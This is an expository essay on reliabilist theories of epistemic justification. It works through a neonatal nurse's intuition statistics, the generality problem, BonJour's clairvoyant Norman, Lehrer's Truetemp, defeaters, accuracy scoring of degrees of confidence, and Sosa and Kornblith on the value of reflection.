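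The theory also allows young children and animals to have justified beliefs. A two-year-old who sees a dog in the garden has no opinion about the reliability of eyesight. If justification required such an opinion, she would not be justified in believing that the dog was there. The theory also explains why justification comes in degrees. A walker who sees a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified than one who glimpses it on a distant ridge because, as Goldman points out, beliefs formed from distant glimpses are more often wrong.

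However, his two lists of processes are weaker support than they look. Beddor notes that an evidentialist can explain them equally well, because perception and good reasoning usually supply evidence, and wishful thinking doesn't.

### Two thousand infants

Suppose a nurse looks at 2,000 infants, of whom 100 have an infection. She feels intuitively that something is wrong with some of them, and the hospital later compares her intuitions with the laboratory results.

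| | Infected | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 95 | 175 |
| No alarm | 20 | 1,805 | 1,825 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

If we count the absence of an alarm as a judgement that the baby is healthy, she is right about 1,885 of 2,000 infants, or 94 per cent. But only 80 of her 175 alarms, or 46 per cent, are correct. Her alarms are probably justified if the first figure measures the reliability of her process, but not if the second does.

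The 94 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a nurse who never raised an alarm would be right about all 1,900 healthy infants, or 95 per cent of the total, without looking at any of them. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, uses a similar case against reliabilism. One in every thousand widgets from a factory is faulty. Smith stamps every widget "OK" while playing a video game, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones carefully tests each widget with a detector that is hard to operate, and she makes about three mistakes in 1,000. Although Smith has the better record, Adler argues that only Jones can know that a particular widget is sound, because Smith would have passed it even if it had been faulty.

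A reliabilist could reply by assessing Jones's passes and rejections separately. If Jones is equally likely to make a mistake with a sound widget and a faulty one, then by a calculation in Adler's paper, a widget that passes the detector has a 99.9997 per cent chance of being sound, which is higher than Smith's 99.9 per cent. Her rejections would be much less reliable, because she would reject about four widgets in every thousand and only one of the four would be faulty. Adler doesn't think such figures settle the matter, because Jones, unlike Smith, has used a proper method of finding out about the widget in front of her.

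The better measure of the reliability of the nurse's alarms seems to be 46 per cent. When she believes that a baby is infected, she is more likely to be wrong than right, and her 1,805 correct silences about other babies don't change that. Many of those silences may not be judgements, because a nurse can walk past a healthy baby without forming any belief about its health. If 46 per cent is the right figure, the alarm alone doesn't justify believing that the baby is infected. It still justifies waking a physician, because it raises the chance of infection from 5 per cent to 46 per cent.

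But this figure depends on the ward as well as the nurse. Suppose she moves to a unit where 1,000 of the 2,000 infants are infected, and she still catches 80 per cent of the infected ones and still raises false alarms about 5 per cent of the healthy ones. Her alarms would then be right 800 times in 850, or 94 per cent of the time.

Even on the first ward, her alarms may not all be equally reliable. Suppose 44 of the 175 were strong and 40 of those were correct, while the other 131 were faint and 40 of those were correct. A strong alarm would then be right 91 per cent of the time and a faint one 31 per cent. If she has a strong alarm tonight, it belongs to three classes with different rates of accuracy, namely all her judgements (94 per cent), all her alarms (46 per cent) and her strong alarms (91 per cent). Goldman's formula gives no way of choosing between these classes.

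### The generality problem

Goldman was aware of this difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998) argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that it is fatal. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process behind her belief is an instance of seeing, perceiving, identifying trees, and forming beliefs indoors in the daytime, and these types of process differ in reliability. Until reliabilists specify which type has to be reliable, their theory has no consequences for any particular belief.

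Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must choose process types by a principle, because anyone can pick a type that fits once they have decided whether a belief is justified. It must give plausible verdicts. It must also remain a theory about reliability. Someone who recognised only two types of process, "believing on adequate evidence" and "believing on inadequate evidence", would only be restating evidentialism.

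Conee and Feldman think everyday categories are too broad. Goldman had contrasted hasty looking with careful looking, but they point out that one glance can give excellent justification for believing that there is a tree in the garden and none for believing that it has a certain number of leaves. The same problem arises for intuition, because "fast judgement" has no single degree of reliability that could settle whether a particular fast judgement is justified.

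Very narrow categories have the opposite fault. Suppose Smith recognises an elm by the tiny notches round the edge of a leaf. Jones, who believes in numerology, counts the same notches, divides by six and gets nine, which he has decided is the magic number for elms. If the relevant type is "believing that something is an elm after seeing exactly these notches", both are perfectly reliable, since only elms have them. A theory that used such narrow types would treat the two beliefs as equally justified, even though Smith has expertise and Jones is merely lucky.

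### Finding the right process

One answer is to classify processes by how ordinary people describe them. Beddor reports experiments in which the philosopher Martin Jönsson showed people clips from television crime dramas and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For twelve of the sixteen clips, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a follow-up, one group rated how reliable the characters' processes were, another rated how justified the characters' beliefs were, and the ratings were strongly correlated. People do seem to sort processes in similar ways, but everyday language is a poor guide here because it puts the best and worst intuitions together. Asked how Darlene knew that the baby was ill, many people would probably say that she had a hunch, and they would say the same of the gambler.

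In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons turns to cognitive psychology instead. Psychologists treat two processes as different if they use different step-by-step procedures, or algorithms, even when both do roughly the same job. A child who multiplies seven by eight by adding seven eight times uses a different algorithm from one who remembers the answer. Lyons adds parameters, by which he means any psychological variables that generally affect how the algorithm runs, including attention, mood, arousal and the strength of the "feeling of knowing". The relevant process type is the complete algorithm together with the values of these parameters.

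This deals well with the harder cases. Smith and the numerologist see the same leaf but use different algorithms, and the numerologist's would give absurd results with most trees. Strong and faint alarms would count as different processes, and so would alarms at the start and end of a shift, if tiredness affects them. Nobody knows what algorithm Darlene's brain was using, so the hospital could not apply the theory directly. It would have to sort her alarms by things it could record, such as their strength and the time of night. This isn't a problem for reliabilists, who never claimed that we can always find out whether a belief is justified.

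Heuristics seem to suit Lyons's approach even better, because a heuristic such as take-the-best is already a list of steps. Lyons says that an algorithm in his sense can be a heuristic that sometimes gets the wrong answer. But the steps alone don't determine how reliable the heuristic is. A burglar who always checks first for an alarm box and avoids any house that has one will do well in a town where every box is real. The same burglar, in the same state of mind, will make many more mistakes in a town where half of the boxes are dummies. Lyons deliberately leaves open which environment counts, which is half of the problem for heuristics.

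Other philosophers reply that the generality problem isn't unique to reliabilism. Juan Comesaña argues that evidentialists will meet the same difficulty when they explain what it is for a belief to rest on certain evidence. Bishop finds a version of it in any theory that lets people justify a belief by reflecting that they formed it in a reliable way, because those people must also say which way they used. If he is right, requiring intuition to be calibrated does not avoid the problem. Someone who must prove that a source is reliable before trusting it must first decide whether the source is the nurse, her alarms or her strong alarms.

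The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later reply in which Goldman doubts that anyone needs a unique description. In the example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots, and can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. The point is fair for basketball, where any sensible description gives much the same answer. It helps less with the infants, because two sensible descriptions give figures of 94 and 46 per cent, and so lead to opposite verdicts on the same alarm.

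### The deceived believer

A different objection is that a belief can be justified without being reliable. In Beddor's version, Renée's life seems ordinary to her, but an evil demon produces all her experiences. When she seems to pick up a coffee cup, there is no cup. Her eyesight almost always misleads her, so process reliabilism implies that the beliefs she forms by sight are unjustified. Yet she seems as reasonable as anyone else. Stewart Cohen and several other philosophers raised this objection in the 1980s, and it is now known as the new evil demon problem.

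The same point holds in a more realistic case. Suppose Darlene moves to a hospital that has just begun using a new skin lotion. Nobody realises that the lotion gives healthy babies the mottled look of infected ones, so most of her alarms are now false. On her first night, she seems just as justified in trusting them as she was at her old hospital.

Some reliabilists accept that Renée's beliefs are unjustified, but say that she is not to blame for them. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer has just broken may be doing 61 miles an hour in a 60 zone while it shows 59. He is speeding, but he has a good excuse. Beddor doubts that Renée has only an excuse. If it looks to her as if she is drinking coffee, it would be strange for her to believe that she isn't, or to have no opinion, so she seems to be believing what she ought to believe.

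Another suggestion is that she deserves credit for her reasoning, which would lead to the truth if she started from true beliefs. But this credit doesn't extend to the beliefs she starts from, such as her belief that there is a cup in her hand. It also wouldn't help Darlene if her alarm comes without any inference.

Reliabilists can also change which world they use to measure reliability. If we judge Renée's eyesight by how well eyesight works in our world, her beliefs are justified. But a philosopher in the demon's world could use the same method to conclude that our beliefs are unjustified. In 1986 Goldman proposed measuring reliability in "normal" worlds, those that fit people's general beliefs about the world. Critics replied that these general beliefs might be unjustified. Other philosophers define normal conditions as those in which a faculty can perform its function, so they need an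 account of what that function is.

Darlene's new hospital is a harder case for these proposals because it is in the real world. A reliabilist might call the lotion abnormal and judge her by her record elsewhere. But if every hospital adopted the lotion, mottled skin would normally not be a sign of illness, and at some point her alarms would stop being reliable even in normal conditions. It is unclear when that would happen, or why her justification on a particular night should depend on which lotion other hospitals used.

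Goldman had considered the reverse problem in 1979. A benevolent demon might make people's wishes come true, and wishful thinking would then be reliable. He wasn't sure whether it would also be justified. One of his suggestions was that people call a belief justified because they think the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not it is. This explains why they approve of Renée and disapprove of wishful thinkers. It is less satisfying as an account of when beliefs deserve approval, because people can be wrong about which processes are reliable.

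### Degrees of confidence

Treating belief as all or nothing does not fit the infant case well. If an alarm leaves the nurse about 46 per cent confident that the baby is infected, she seems to have made no mistake. Several philosophers have therefore extended reliabilism to degrees of confidence, which can be more or less accurate but not true or false.

One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between a person's confidence in a statement and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in a statement scores 0.16 if it is true and 0.36 if it is false. The average score of a process's judgements is a measure of its reliability. If the nurse felt 90 per cent sure of infection at every alarm, her average score for the 175 alarms would be 0.44. If she felt 46 per cent sure each time, it would be 0.25, the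 lowest average possible for these alarms with any fixed level of confidence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff Dunn and Weng Hong Tang object that this measure is unfair to moderate confidence, which can never earn a very good score. Someone who sees a vague shape that might be a horse ought to be only moderately confident that it is one. Dunn prefers to ask whether a process is well calibrated, meaning that its levels of confidence match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it will rain on eighty of them. The nurse who is 46 per cent confident at each alarm is almost perfectly calibrated.

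But a nurse who never looks at the babies and gives each of them a 5 per cent chance of infection is also well calibrated, since 5 per cent are infected. Tang objects to calibration on similar grounds, because a process can be well calibrated while ignoring relevant evidence. The Brier score distinguishes the two nurses. Over all 2,000 infants, the nurse who never looks averages 0.048, while the one who is 46 per cent confident of infection after an alarm and 1 per cent confident otherwise averages 0.032.

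In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor combines reliabilism with Bayesianism. Bayesianism is the theory that degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability and that people should revise them by a fixed rule when they get new evidence. For the nurse, that rule raises a starting confidence of 5 per cent to 46 per cent after an alarm. But someone who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese can follow the rule correctly and stay certain. Beddor proposes that a person's starting confidence is justified only if it would be accurate enough, on average, across situations relevantly like the person's own.

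Suppose there are two such situations, and it rains in one of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, 90 per cent confidence in rain has an average accuracy of 0.59, 20 per cent has 0.66, and 50 per cent has 0.75, the highest possible. In general, the most reliable starting confidence in a claim equals the share of relevant situations in which the claim is true.

Beddor suggests setting the standard for accuracy at the best score the person can achieve on the subject. This answers the complaint about moderate confidence, because moderate confidence may be the best anyone can do when looking at a vague shape in the distance. But it also sets a lower standard for people with less ability, so it may be too lenient for a beginner who can only guess.

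Tang proposes that a degree of confidence should rest on some ground and match the actual chance of being right, given that ground. A case that Beddor adapts from Comesaña suggests that this isn't enough. A trainee doctor sees a patient with a pattern of symptoms that only one disease can cause, but he hasn't studied and doesn't know about the connection. If the symptoms happened to make him almost certain that the patient had the disease, his confidence would match the actual chance, but he would have no more reason for it than for a guess.

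## Reliable judgement that one has no reason to trust

The trainee doctor's confidence would match the real odds only by luck. In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), BonJour imagined a man whose special power makes him right every time, but who has no more reason than the trainee to trust what comes into his head.

Norman is a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. He has never checked it, and he has no evidence about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. He hasn't read or heard this, and no mental picture comes with it. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it.

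The simplest form of process reliabilism implies that Norman's belief is justified. BonJour thought it obviously wasn't. If he was right, a hunch needs more than a reliable source to deserve trust. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about what else it needs and whether that amounts to a reason.

### What Norman thinks of himself

BonJour asked what Norman believes about his own abilities, and argued that his belief about the President is irrational on either answer:

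1. Suppose Norman believes that he is clairvoyant. He has no grounds for thinking so, which makes that belief irrational. If he gave it up he would also stop believing that the President is in New York, so his belief about the President is irrational too.
2. Suppose he doesn't believe that he is clairvoyant. Then, as far as he can tell, there is no way he could know where the President is. He ought to treat the belief as a stray hunch and drop it, and he is irrational if he keeps it.

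Jennifer Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, finds the first argument unclear. BonJour concedes in an endnote that Norman's belief in his clairvoyance isn't his reason for thinking that the President is in New York. His belief in his clairvoyance may only stop him from questioning whether the President is there. Depending on a mistake in that way isn't always a fault. A nervous student who wrongly thinks that a test won't count may do the sums better as a result, and her working still justifies her answers.

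The second argument is stronger. Most people can't explain how they recognise a friend's face, but they know that they are looking at it. Norman, however, can't trace his belief to sight, memory, testimony or anything else he knows about.

Keith Lehrer's 1990 example of Mr Truetemp has the same structure. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the figure. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never looks at a thermometer. When the thought comes to him that it is 104 degrees, he accepts it, and he is right. Lehrer thought it obvious that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, and other philosophers have used the case to argue that his belief isn't justified either.

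Truetemp is harder for reliabilists to explain away than Norman. They could say that a way of forming beliefs has to be reliable in the actual world, or in normal conditions, and that Norman's clairvoyance isn't. But nobody in the actual world has a device like Truetemp's, and it would work in the situations most like ours where somebody did. Beddor adds that the surgeon designed the device to measure temperature accurately, so it will be reliable in any conditions that count as normal for it.

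According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on how reliable they think each one is, and judge new cases by their resemblance to items on the lists. Norman's clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which most people would put on the bad list. This could explain why readers condemn Norman's belief even if it is justified. But Truetemp's device doesn't resemble anything on either list. Nagel asks why readers react against Truetemp's belief instead of having no reaction, especially since people tend to credit others too readily with knowing things they themselves know to be true.

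### Born with it or struck by it

Lyons thinks the problem is where Norman's power came from. BonJour doesn't say, but Lyons suspects that readers imagine a recent accident with radioactive waste or a prank by a neurosurgeon. In his view, a belief that doesn't rest on other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a reliable "primal system". Introspection can't reveal how such a system works, and the system develops through both learning and innate constraints. He counts eyesight as a primal system, but not Truetemp's device.

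To test this, Lyons describes an alien, whom Beddor calls Nyrmoon. His species has evolved clairvoyance that works by detecting faint energy signals from distant events. Nyrmoon is so unreflective that he has never formed an opinion about whether it is reliable. One day he has a hunch that his president is in the city of Nu Yark, and he believes it. Lyons thinks this belief is justified. If so, a belief can be justified because the faculty that produced it has the right sort of history, even if the person has no reason to trust that faculty. That account would fit the hunches of experienced nurses, which develop through learning and work in hidden ways.

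Beddor replies with the case of Nyrmoon's cousin, Noramoon. She was born without clairvoyance because of a birth defect, but an hour later radioactive waste happened to give her a version even more reliable than her relatives'. She too believes that the president is in Nu Yark. Lyons's theory implies that only Nyrmoon's belief is justified. Beddor thinks Noramoon's is just as justified, but accepts that some readers will disagree. It is hard to see why an accident in her first hour should count against a faculty she has used successfully ever since. A defender of Lyons could say that her power is close enough to the one her species evolved, but then her justification would depend on what her relatives can do.

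### Part of the person's character

Another suggestion is that Norman's power isn't properly his own. John Greco's theory, agent reliabilism, requires a justified belief to come from stable and reliable dispositions that are part of the believer's "cognitive character". A disposition is part of that character only if it fits in well with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. Greco writes that Truetemp accepts the truth "because the tempucomp [his implant] is reliable, not because he is reliable". This captures the feeling that the device is foreign to him.

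It is less clear what fitting in requires. Greco proposes that a disposition fits in less well if it produces few beliefs and these have little to do with the person's other beliefs. But Norman could have a clairvoyant belief every day, each consistent with what he sees and hears. An artificial origin doesn't prevent a faculty from fitting in either. Beddor imagines somebody who sees better after a cataract operation she doesn't know she had. Her new beliefs about what she sees are surely justified, although a surgeon put the lens there. If the lens can become part of her eyesight, Greco needs to explain why the device can't become part of Truetemp's mind.

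Greco also says that a well-integrated faculty must respond to counterevidence. If the rest of what Norman knows suggests that he can't have found out where the President is through clairvoyance, he should give up the belief it produced. This requirement looks more promising, but it concerns Norman's evidence more than his character.

### Norman's evidence against himself

BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence either way about his power. Goldman replied in 1986 that this is hard to imagine. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would by now have had beliefs he couldn't explain, and most of those he checked would have turned out to be true. He has noticed nothing like this, so he ought to conclude that he probably isn't clairvoyant.

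This reasoning can be strong. Suppose Norman started out thinking there was a one in two chance that he was clairvoyant. Suppose also that nine in ten clairvoyants would have noticed some sign of it by his age, and that nobody else would. Since he has noticed nothing, he should now put the chance at one in eleven. Most people would start far below one in two, because they have heard of self-proclaimed clairvoyants who turned out to be cranks.

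On this account, Norman's mistake is to ignore an argument that his hunches are unreliable, which he could construct from what he already knows. He doesn't need an argument that they are reliable before he can trust them. In principle, this is a much weaker requirement than BonJour's, but the two can come close in practice, because an adult who has had many chances to see whether a faculty works, and has seen no sign that it does, has a reason to distrust it.

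Beddor tests Goldman's diagnosis by making Norman a baby. Baby Norman sees his mother and knows by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. He hasn't lived long enough for a lack of evidence that he is clairvoyant to suggest that he isn't. Beddor is inclined to think that the belief about his father is justified, and that there is at least an important difference between the baby and the man, which gives Goldman some support. But anyone who thinks the baby's clairvoyant belief is less justified than his belief about his mother needs a further explanation. Beddor points out that they could combine Goldman's answer with Lyons's, so that a strange origin makes the clairvoyant beliefs of both the baby and the adult less justified, and contrary evidence weakens the adult's further.

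Nyrmoon might also seem a problem for Goldman, because he is supposed to be just like Norman from the inside. If Norman has evidence against his belief, Nyrmoon should have it too. The philosopher Harmen Ghijsen answers that readers naturally assume that Nyrmoon has used his power before and seen it work, even if he has never thought about it, and that he knows others of his species have it. Without these assumptions, it is much less obvious that his belief is justified.

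### Explaining defeaters

Goldman's reply relies on defeaters, which reliabilists need to account for even if they are not worried about clairvoyants. In one of Beddor's examples, Dina visits an exhibition and sees a sculpture that looks red. Steph, a staff member, tells her that it is white and lit by hidden red lights. In fact, the sculpture is red, the lighting is normal and Dina has good eyesight, so her belief that it is red comes from a reliable process. Yet she would not be justified in ignoring what Steph said.

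Reliabilists could respond that Steph's remark changes the process, because Dina is now looking while ignoring a warning, which is unreliable. But most people would still say that she believes it because she saw it, so this response depends on how reliabilists solve the generality problem. They would also have to show that ignoring a warning makes a process unreliable whenever it removes justification.

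Goldman had offered a different account in 1979. On his account, a belief loses its justification if the person could have used another reliable process as well and would then not have held the belief. Dina could have believed Steph, who is usually right, and would then have stopped thinking that the sculpture was red. Goldman had in mind processes such as recalling what one has already learnt and working out what follows from it. He excluded processes such as gathering new evidence, because a belief can be justified now even if further research would overturn it.

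Beddor describes three cases that this account gets wrong.

- Just after Steph speaks, the curator, Cora, tells Dina that Steph is thinking of a different exhibition. Dina is now justified again in believing that the sculpture is red. But she could still believe Steph, who is still usually right, so Goldman's account implies that she isn't.
- Harry sees a tree in good light. He is also very good at predicting what Peter Unger, who defended scepticism in 1975, would have advised anyone to believe, and he admires Unger so much that he would follow the advice. If he thought about it, he would stop believing in the tree. His belief seems justified all the same, because he has no good reason to consult an imaginary sceptic.
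- Masha tells Clarence that his department will be hiring next year, and later Victor tells him that it has cancelled the search. Both are generally reliable, but Clarence hates Victor so much that he can't believe anything Victor says. His belief that there will be a job is no longer justified, although there seems to be no process he could use that would make him give it up.

The obvious repair is to count only processes that the person could and *should* have used. That would deal with Harry's case, since he has no duty to think about Unger. But how people should form their beliefs is much of what a theory of justification is supposed to explain.

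### Adding evidence to reliability

Several philosophers have responded by combining reliabilism with its traditional rival, evidentialism. Comesaña proposed that a justified belief must be based on evidence the person has, and that forming that kind of belief on that kind of evidence must be reliable. Norman's belief just pops into his head, so it fails this test. The proposal gives reason a larger role than Goldman's reply does, because a person needs something in favour of a belief and not just the absence of anything against it, though they don't necessarily need an opinion about their own reliability.

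Beddor imagines that Norman's hunches come with a special taste in the mouth or a ringing in the ears. Norman would then have a mental state on which to base his belief. If only a reliable clairvoyant could have that experience, it would also be an excellent indication that the President is in New York. So if evidence supports a belief whenever it makes the belief objectively likely, Norman's belief meets these theories' conditions for justification. The trainee doctor's case raises the same problem, since his patient's symptoms pointed to one disease but he didn't recognise their significance. Partly because of that example, Comesaña now says that evidence must make a belief probable in a different sense, which he doesn't explain in terms of how often such beliefs are true. Beddor thinks this gives up a main attraction of reliabilism. The requirement may also be too strict, because if Norman's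 hunch isn't evidence, Nyrmoon's presumably isn't either.

A second type of theory adds a condition about the person's total evidence. Dina's belief then has to come from a reliable process and also fit all her evidence, including what Steph said. Beddor considers the way such theories handle defeaters one of the strongest arguments for them, but he objects that they don't explain why justification requires both conditions. If following one's total evidence matters because it tends to lead to the truth, a reliabilist should be able to derive the evidence condition from reliability.

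He sketches two ways of doing so. The first defines reasons by reliability. An experience gives someone a reason to believe something if they can use a reliable process that leads from that experience to that belief. A defeater is another reason, either to think that the belief is false or to think that the original reason doesn't indicate the truth. To work out which reasons survive, Beddor borrows a procedure from John Pollock. Every reason starts as "in". At each later stage, a reason is "out" if it is defeated by another reason that was "in" at the previous stage. In Dina's case, the stages go as follows.

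| Reason | Start | First stage | Second stage and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sculpture looks red | In | Out | In |
| Steph says the lights are red | In | Out | Out |
| Cora says Steph is mistaken | In | In | In |

The look of the sculpture still counts as a reason, so Dina is justified in believing that it is red. Harry is justified too, because a prediction about Unger's advice gives him no reason to think that the tree isn't there or that his eyes are misleading him. Norman's hunch does give him a reason to believe that the President is in New York, but his lack of any past sign of clairvoyance defeats that reason. Clarence may still be a problem for this theory, because it also relies on what a person is able to do, and he seems unable to believe Victor.

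The second way applies to degrees of confidence. The Bayesian rule for revising confidence requires people to take account of all their evidence. Briggs and Pettigrew have proved that, given certain ways of scoring accuracy, any plan that breaks the rule is less accurate than some plan that follows it, whatever the world is like. So a perfectly reliable way of revising confidence would give the same results as the rule, and a person who ignored a warning would not be perfectly reliable.

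Beddor acknowledges two weak points in this argument. First, reliabilists have never required perfect reliability, and nobody follows the Bayesian rule exactly. He suggests requiring the most reliable process the person can use, and Dina could easily have become less sure after hearing Steph. Second, the proof adds together the accuracy of a person's confidence before and after the new evidence. If only the later confidence counts, the result no longer holds in every possible world, though following the rule may still be the most reliable policy in normal conditions.

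Beddor concludes that these are the most promising versions of reliabilism, but admits that neither solves the generality problem or explains why the demon's victim seems justified. Both versions give evidence a substantial role again, but require little reasoning. Baby Norman could have a reason in Beddor's sense without being able to state it or knowing that it was a reason.

### Are the examples misleading?

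All of these theories are meant to respect the impression that Norman and Truetemp are unjustified. Nagel thinks that the impression may be mistaken, or at least that it isn't evidence against reliabilism. She notices that in Lehrer's story the device first makes Truetemp think of a temperature, and then he accepts the thought. BonJour later told a similar story about Amanda, a woman who "generally accepts" the clairvoyant beliefs that spontaneously occur to her.

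Accepting a strange thought is usually deliberate. If someone suddenly had the idea that it was exactly 104 degrees, they would stop and ask where it had come from. Such checking is reliable only if the person has something relevant to check the thought against, and Truetemp has nothing. So if readers are judging the second stage, they are right to disapprove, and a reliabilist can agree.

Lehrer anticipated part of this by having the device also cause the acceptance, so the two stages together might seem reliable. Nagel answers that the device would make Truetemp accept whatever figure it produced, even one five degrees too high, so he is just lucky that it is accurate. But a critic could add a safety switch that turns the device off if it ever becomes inaccurate. Nagel replies that readers can't easily imagine this as acceptance, since ordinary acceptance works on what is in a person's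 conscious mind. That may explain why readers would find Truetemp unjustified in the modified case, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong.

She also considers the possibility that the examples concern the first stage, before any reflection. In that case, BonJour's argument has a gap. He shows that Norman would be irresponsible if he thought about his belief, found no support for it and kept it anyway. It doesn't follow that there was anything wrong with the belief when it first occurred to him. Norman didn't choose to have it and couldn't have avoided it by trying harder. Zalabardo similarly argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of what it is to believe rationally and responsibly.

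Nagel suggests that readers miss this gap because people find it hard to imagine a more naive state of mind than their own. Once they start to worry about how Norman could know where the President is, they judge him as if he were worrying too. If that is right, their verdict on his unreflective belief may be unreliable. But Nagel acknowledges that this defence is risky for reliabilists, because their theory also depends on verdicts about examples. She thinks their best examples are everyday ones, such as remembering a familiar fact, in which neither the reader nor the believer is suspicious.

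A more ordinary example changes many people's reactions. Amia Srinivasan compares Norman with Nour, who leaves a dinner convinced that her host is racist but can't say what gave him away. Her belief comes from a reliable sensitivity to how racist people behave. Srinivasan expects readers to side with Nour, even though she understands the source of her belief no better than Norman does. The philosopher Schwarz doubts that this helps externalism much, because a counterexample to one theory doesn't show that its rival is correct, especially if the rival has counterexamples of its own. Goldman's diagnosis also suggests that Nour, unlike Norman, has probably had similar impressions before and later found out whether they were right.

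### A nurse at three points in her career

Suppose a nurse called Anna grew up on a sheep farm and saw many newborn lambs fall ill. Sick lambs and infected premature babies happen to look alike in ways that nobody has noticed. On her first day in neonatal intensive care, a baby looks wrong to her and she believes that it has an infection. Such hunches of hers are right eight times in ten and will stay that accurate, but she has no idea that they are reliable.

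Simple reliabilism implies that Anna's belief is justified on that first day. Lyons would probably agree, since she learnt to see illness in this way and can't observe how she does it, but BonJour would not. Goldman's reply gives a less obvious result. Like Baby Norman, Anna has had no chance to test her hunches about babies, so their lack of past success is no evidence against them. But she knows that she is a beginner and that beginners are usually bad at difficult diagnoses, which seems enough to defeat her belief unless she has some reason to think herself an exception.

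Six years later, Anna's hunches are exactly as accurate as before. For many of her hunches in those years, blood culture results came back the next day, and most confirmed what she thought. She has never counted the results or asked herself whether she is good at spotting infections. According to psychological research that Nagel cites, people's confidence in everyday judgements depends on feelings such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and they learn from feedback which of these feelings go with being right. If so, Anna's confidence in her hunches partly reflects how they have turned out, even though she couldn't give the figures.

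She is also no longer a beginner, so the old defeater is gone. On Goldman's and Beddor's accounts, her belief that a baby is infected is now justified, though it wasn't on her first day. The change comes from evidence she has absorbed without reasoning about it, since her reliability hasn't increased. A strict internalist may still ask whether she could recall enough of those cases. And if the ward had always moved sick babies elsewhere before their results arrived, six years of work would have given her far less evidence.

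Suppose the hospital carries out an audit and tells Anna that her hunches are right only one time in ten. In fact a clerk has confused her file with a colleague's. She still recognises infections as well as ever, so simple reliabilism implies that she can go on trusting her hunches, which seems wrong. If she thinks the audit is 90 per cent likely to be correct, and that otherwise her hunches are right eight times in ten, her confidence after an alarm should fall from 80 per cent to 17 per cent. If she thinks the audit is as likely to be wrong as right, because it conflicts so sharply with what she remembers, her confidence should fall to 45 per cent. In either case she should still call a doctor, but she is no longer justified in believing that the baby is infected. When the clerk finds the mistake and tells her, she regains her justification without becoming any better at recognising infections.

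Instead of doing this arithmetic, Anna might just feel less sure of herself, as people often do after criticism. But that feeling could easily be too strong or too weak. To decide how much to trust the audit, she would have to think explicitly about how the hospital collected its figures and how well she remembers her own cases.

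## Does reflection make a judgement more trustworthy?

When Anna considers whether to believe the audit, she is judging her own ability to judge babies rather than judging a baby. Philosophers call this reflection. Ernest Sosa has long argued that reflection can turn ordinary knowledge into something better. Hilary Kornblith replies that reflection is another way of forming beliefs, and may be no more accurate than the hunches it examines. Their dispute is partly about what knowledge is, but it also depends on whether people judge better when they stop to think, which psychologists have tested.

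### Animal and reflective knowledge

Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilled archer's shot can still hit the target by luck, for example if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot "apt" only if it succeeds because of the archer's skill. Similarly, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, meaning a reliable ability to tell true from false.

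Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. It requires no opinion about one's own abilities, so Darlene had it at first glance if her skill explains why she was right. Even Norman, the clairvoyant with no reason to trust his power, might have it. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Sosa defined reflective knowledge as apt belief that the person also aptly believes to be apt. To have it, Darlene would also have to judge, competently and correctly, that her hunch came from skill, not luck.

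Sosa applies the same scheme to philosophical intuitions. Miščević (2015) explains in *Intuitions* that Sosa sees an intuition as an attraction to a claim that comes simply from considering and understanding it. On this view, an intuition justifies belief if it comes from a competence, such as the one that lets people see that a square has four sides. The belief can be justified without reflection, but reflection adds a further layer of justification.

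*Reflection and Agency in Reflective Knowledge* identifies defensibility and coherence as the two reasons that layer is supposed to be worth having. Someone with only animal knowledge may have to answer "maybe" when asked whether she really knows. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reflective Knowledge*, Sosa compares her position to "lucking into some benefit in the dark". A nurse with reflective knowledge could tell a sceptical physician why her hunches deserve attention.

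Coherence is harder to defend, since false beliefs can fit together too. Sosa accepts that it is worth little on its own. He compares it to a good memory, which doesn't help someone whose eyes constantly deceive her but gives someone with good eyesight a fuller grasp of the truth. He also thinks reflection should draw on abilities other than the one being examined. He pictures justification as a spider's web, in which every strand helps hold the others, rather than a pipeline from a single source. Anna would gain very little if her only ground for trusting her hunches were another hunch that they were good, whereas remembering the blood culture results gives her much more.

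### Kornblith's objections

Kornblith (2009), in *Sosa in perspective*, argued that the distinction between animal and reflective knowledge cannot do the work Sosa gives it. He extended the criticism to other philosophers in his book *On Reflection* (2012). One of his arguments is that a general demand for reflection can never be met:

1. Suppose a belief is unsatisfactory if the believer hasn't checked where it came from.
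2. Checking it produces another belief, that the source of the original one is reliable.
3. If the believer hasn't checked the source of this new belief, it is unsatisfactory for the same reason.
4. So the believer must check that too, and the checking never ends.

If we stop the series by accepting one unchecked belief about reliability, it becomes unclear why we couldn't have accepted the unchecked hunch.

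Kornblith also thinks people trust reflection because they have a misleading picture of it. They feel as if they step back from their own minds and inspect them from outside, but they are using those same minds to do it. Whether reflection makes their beliefs more accurate is an empirical question.

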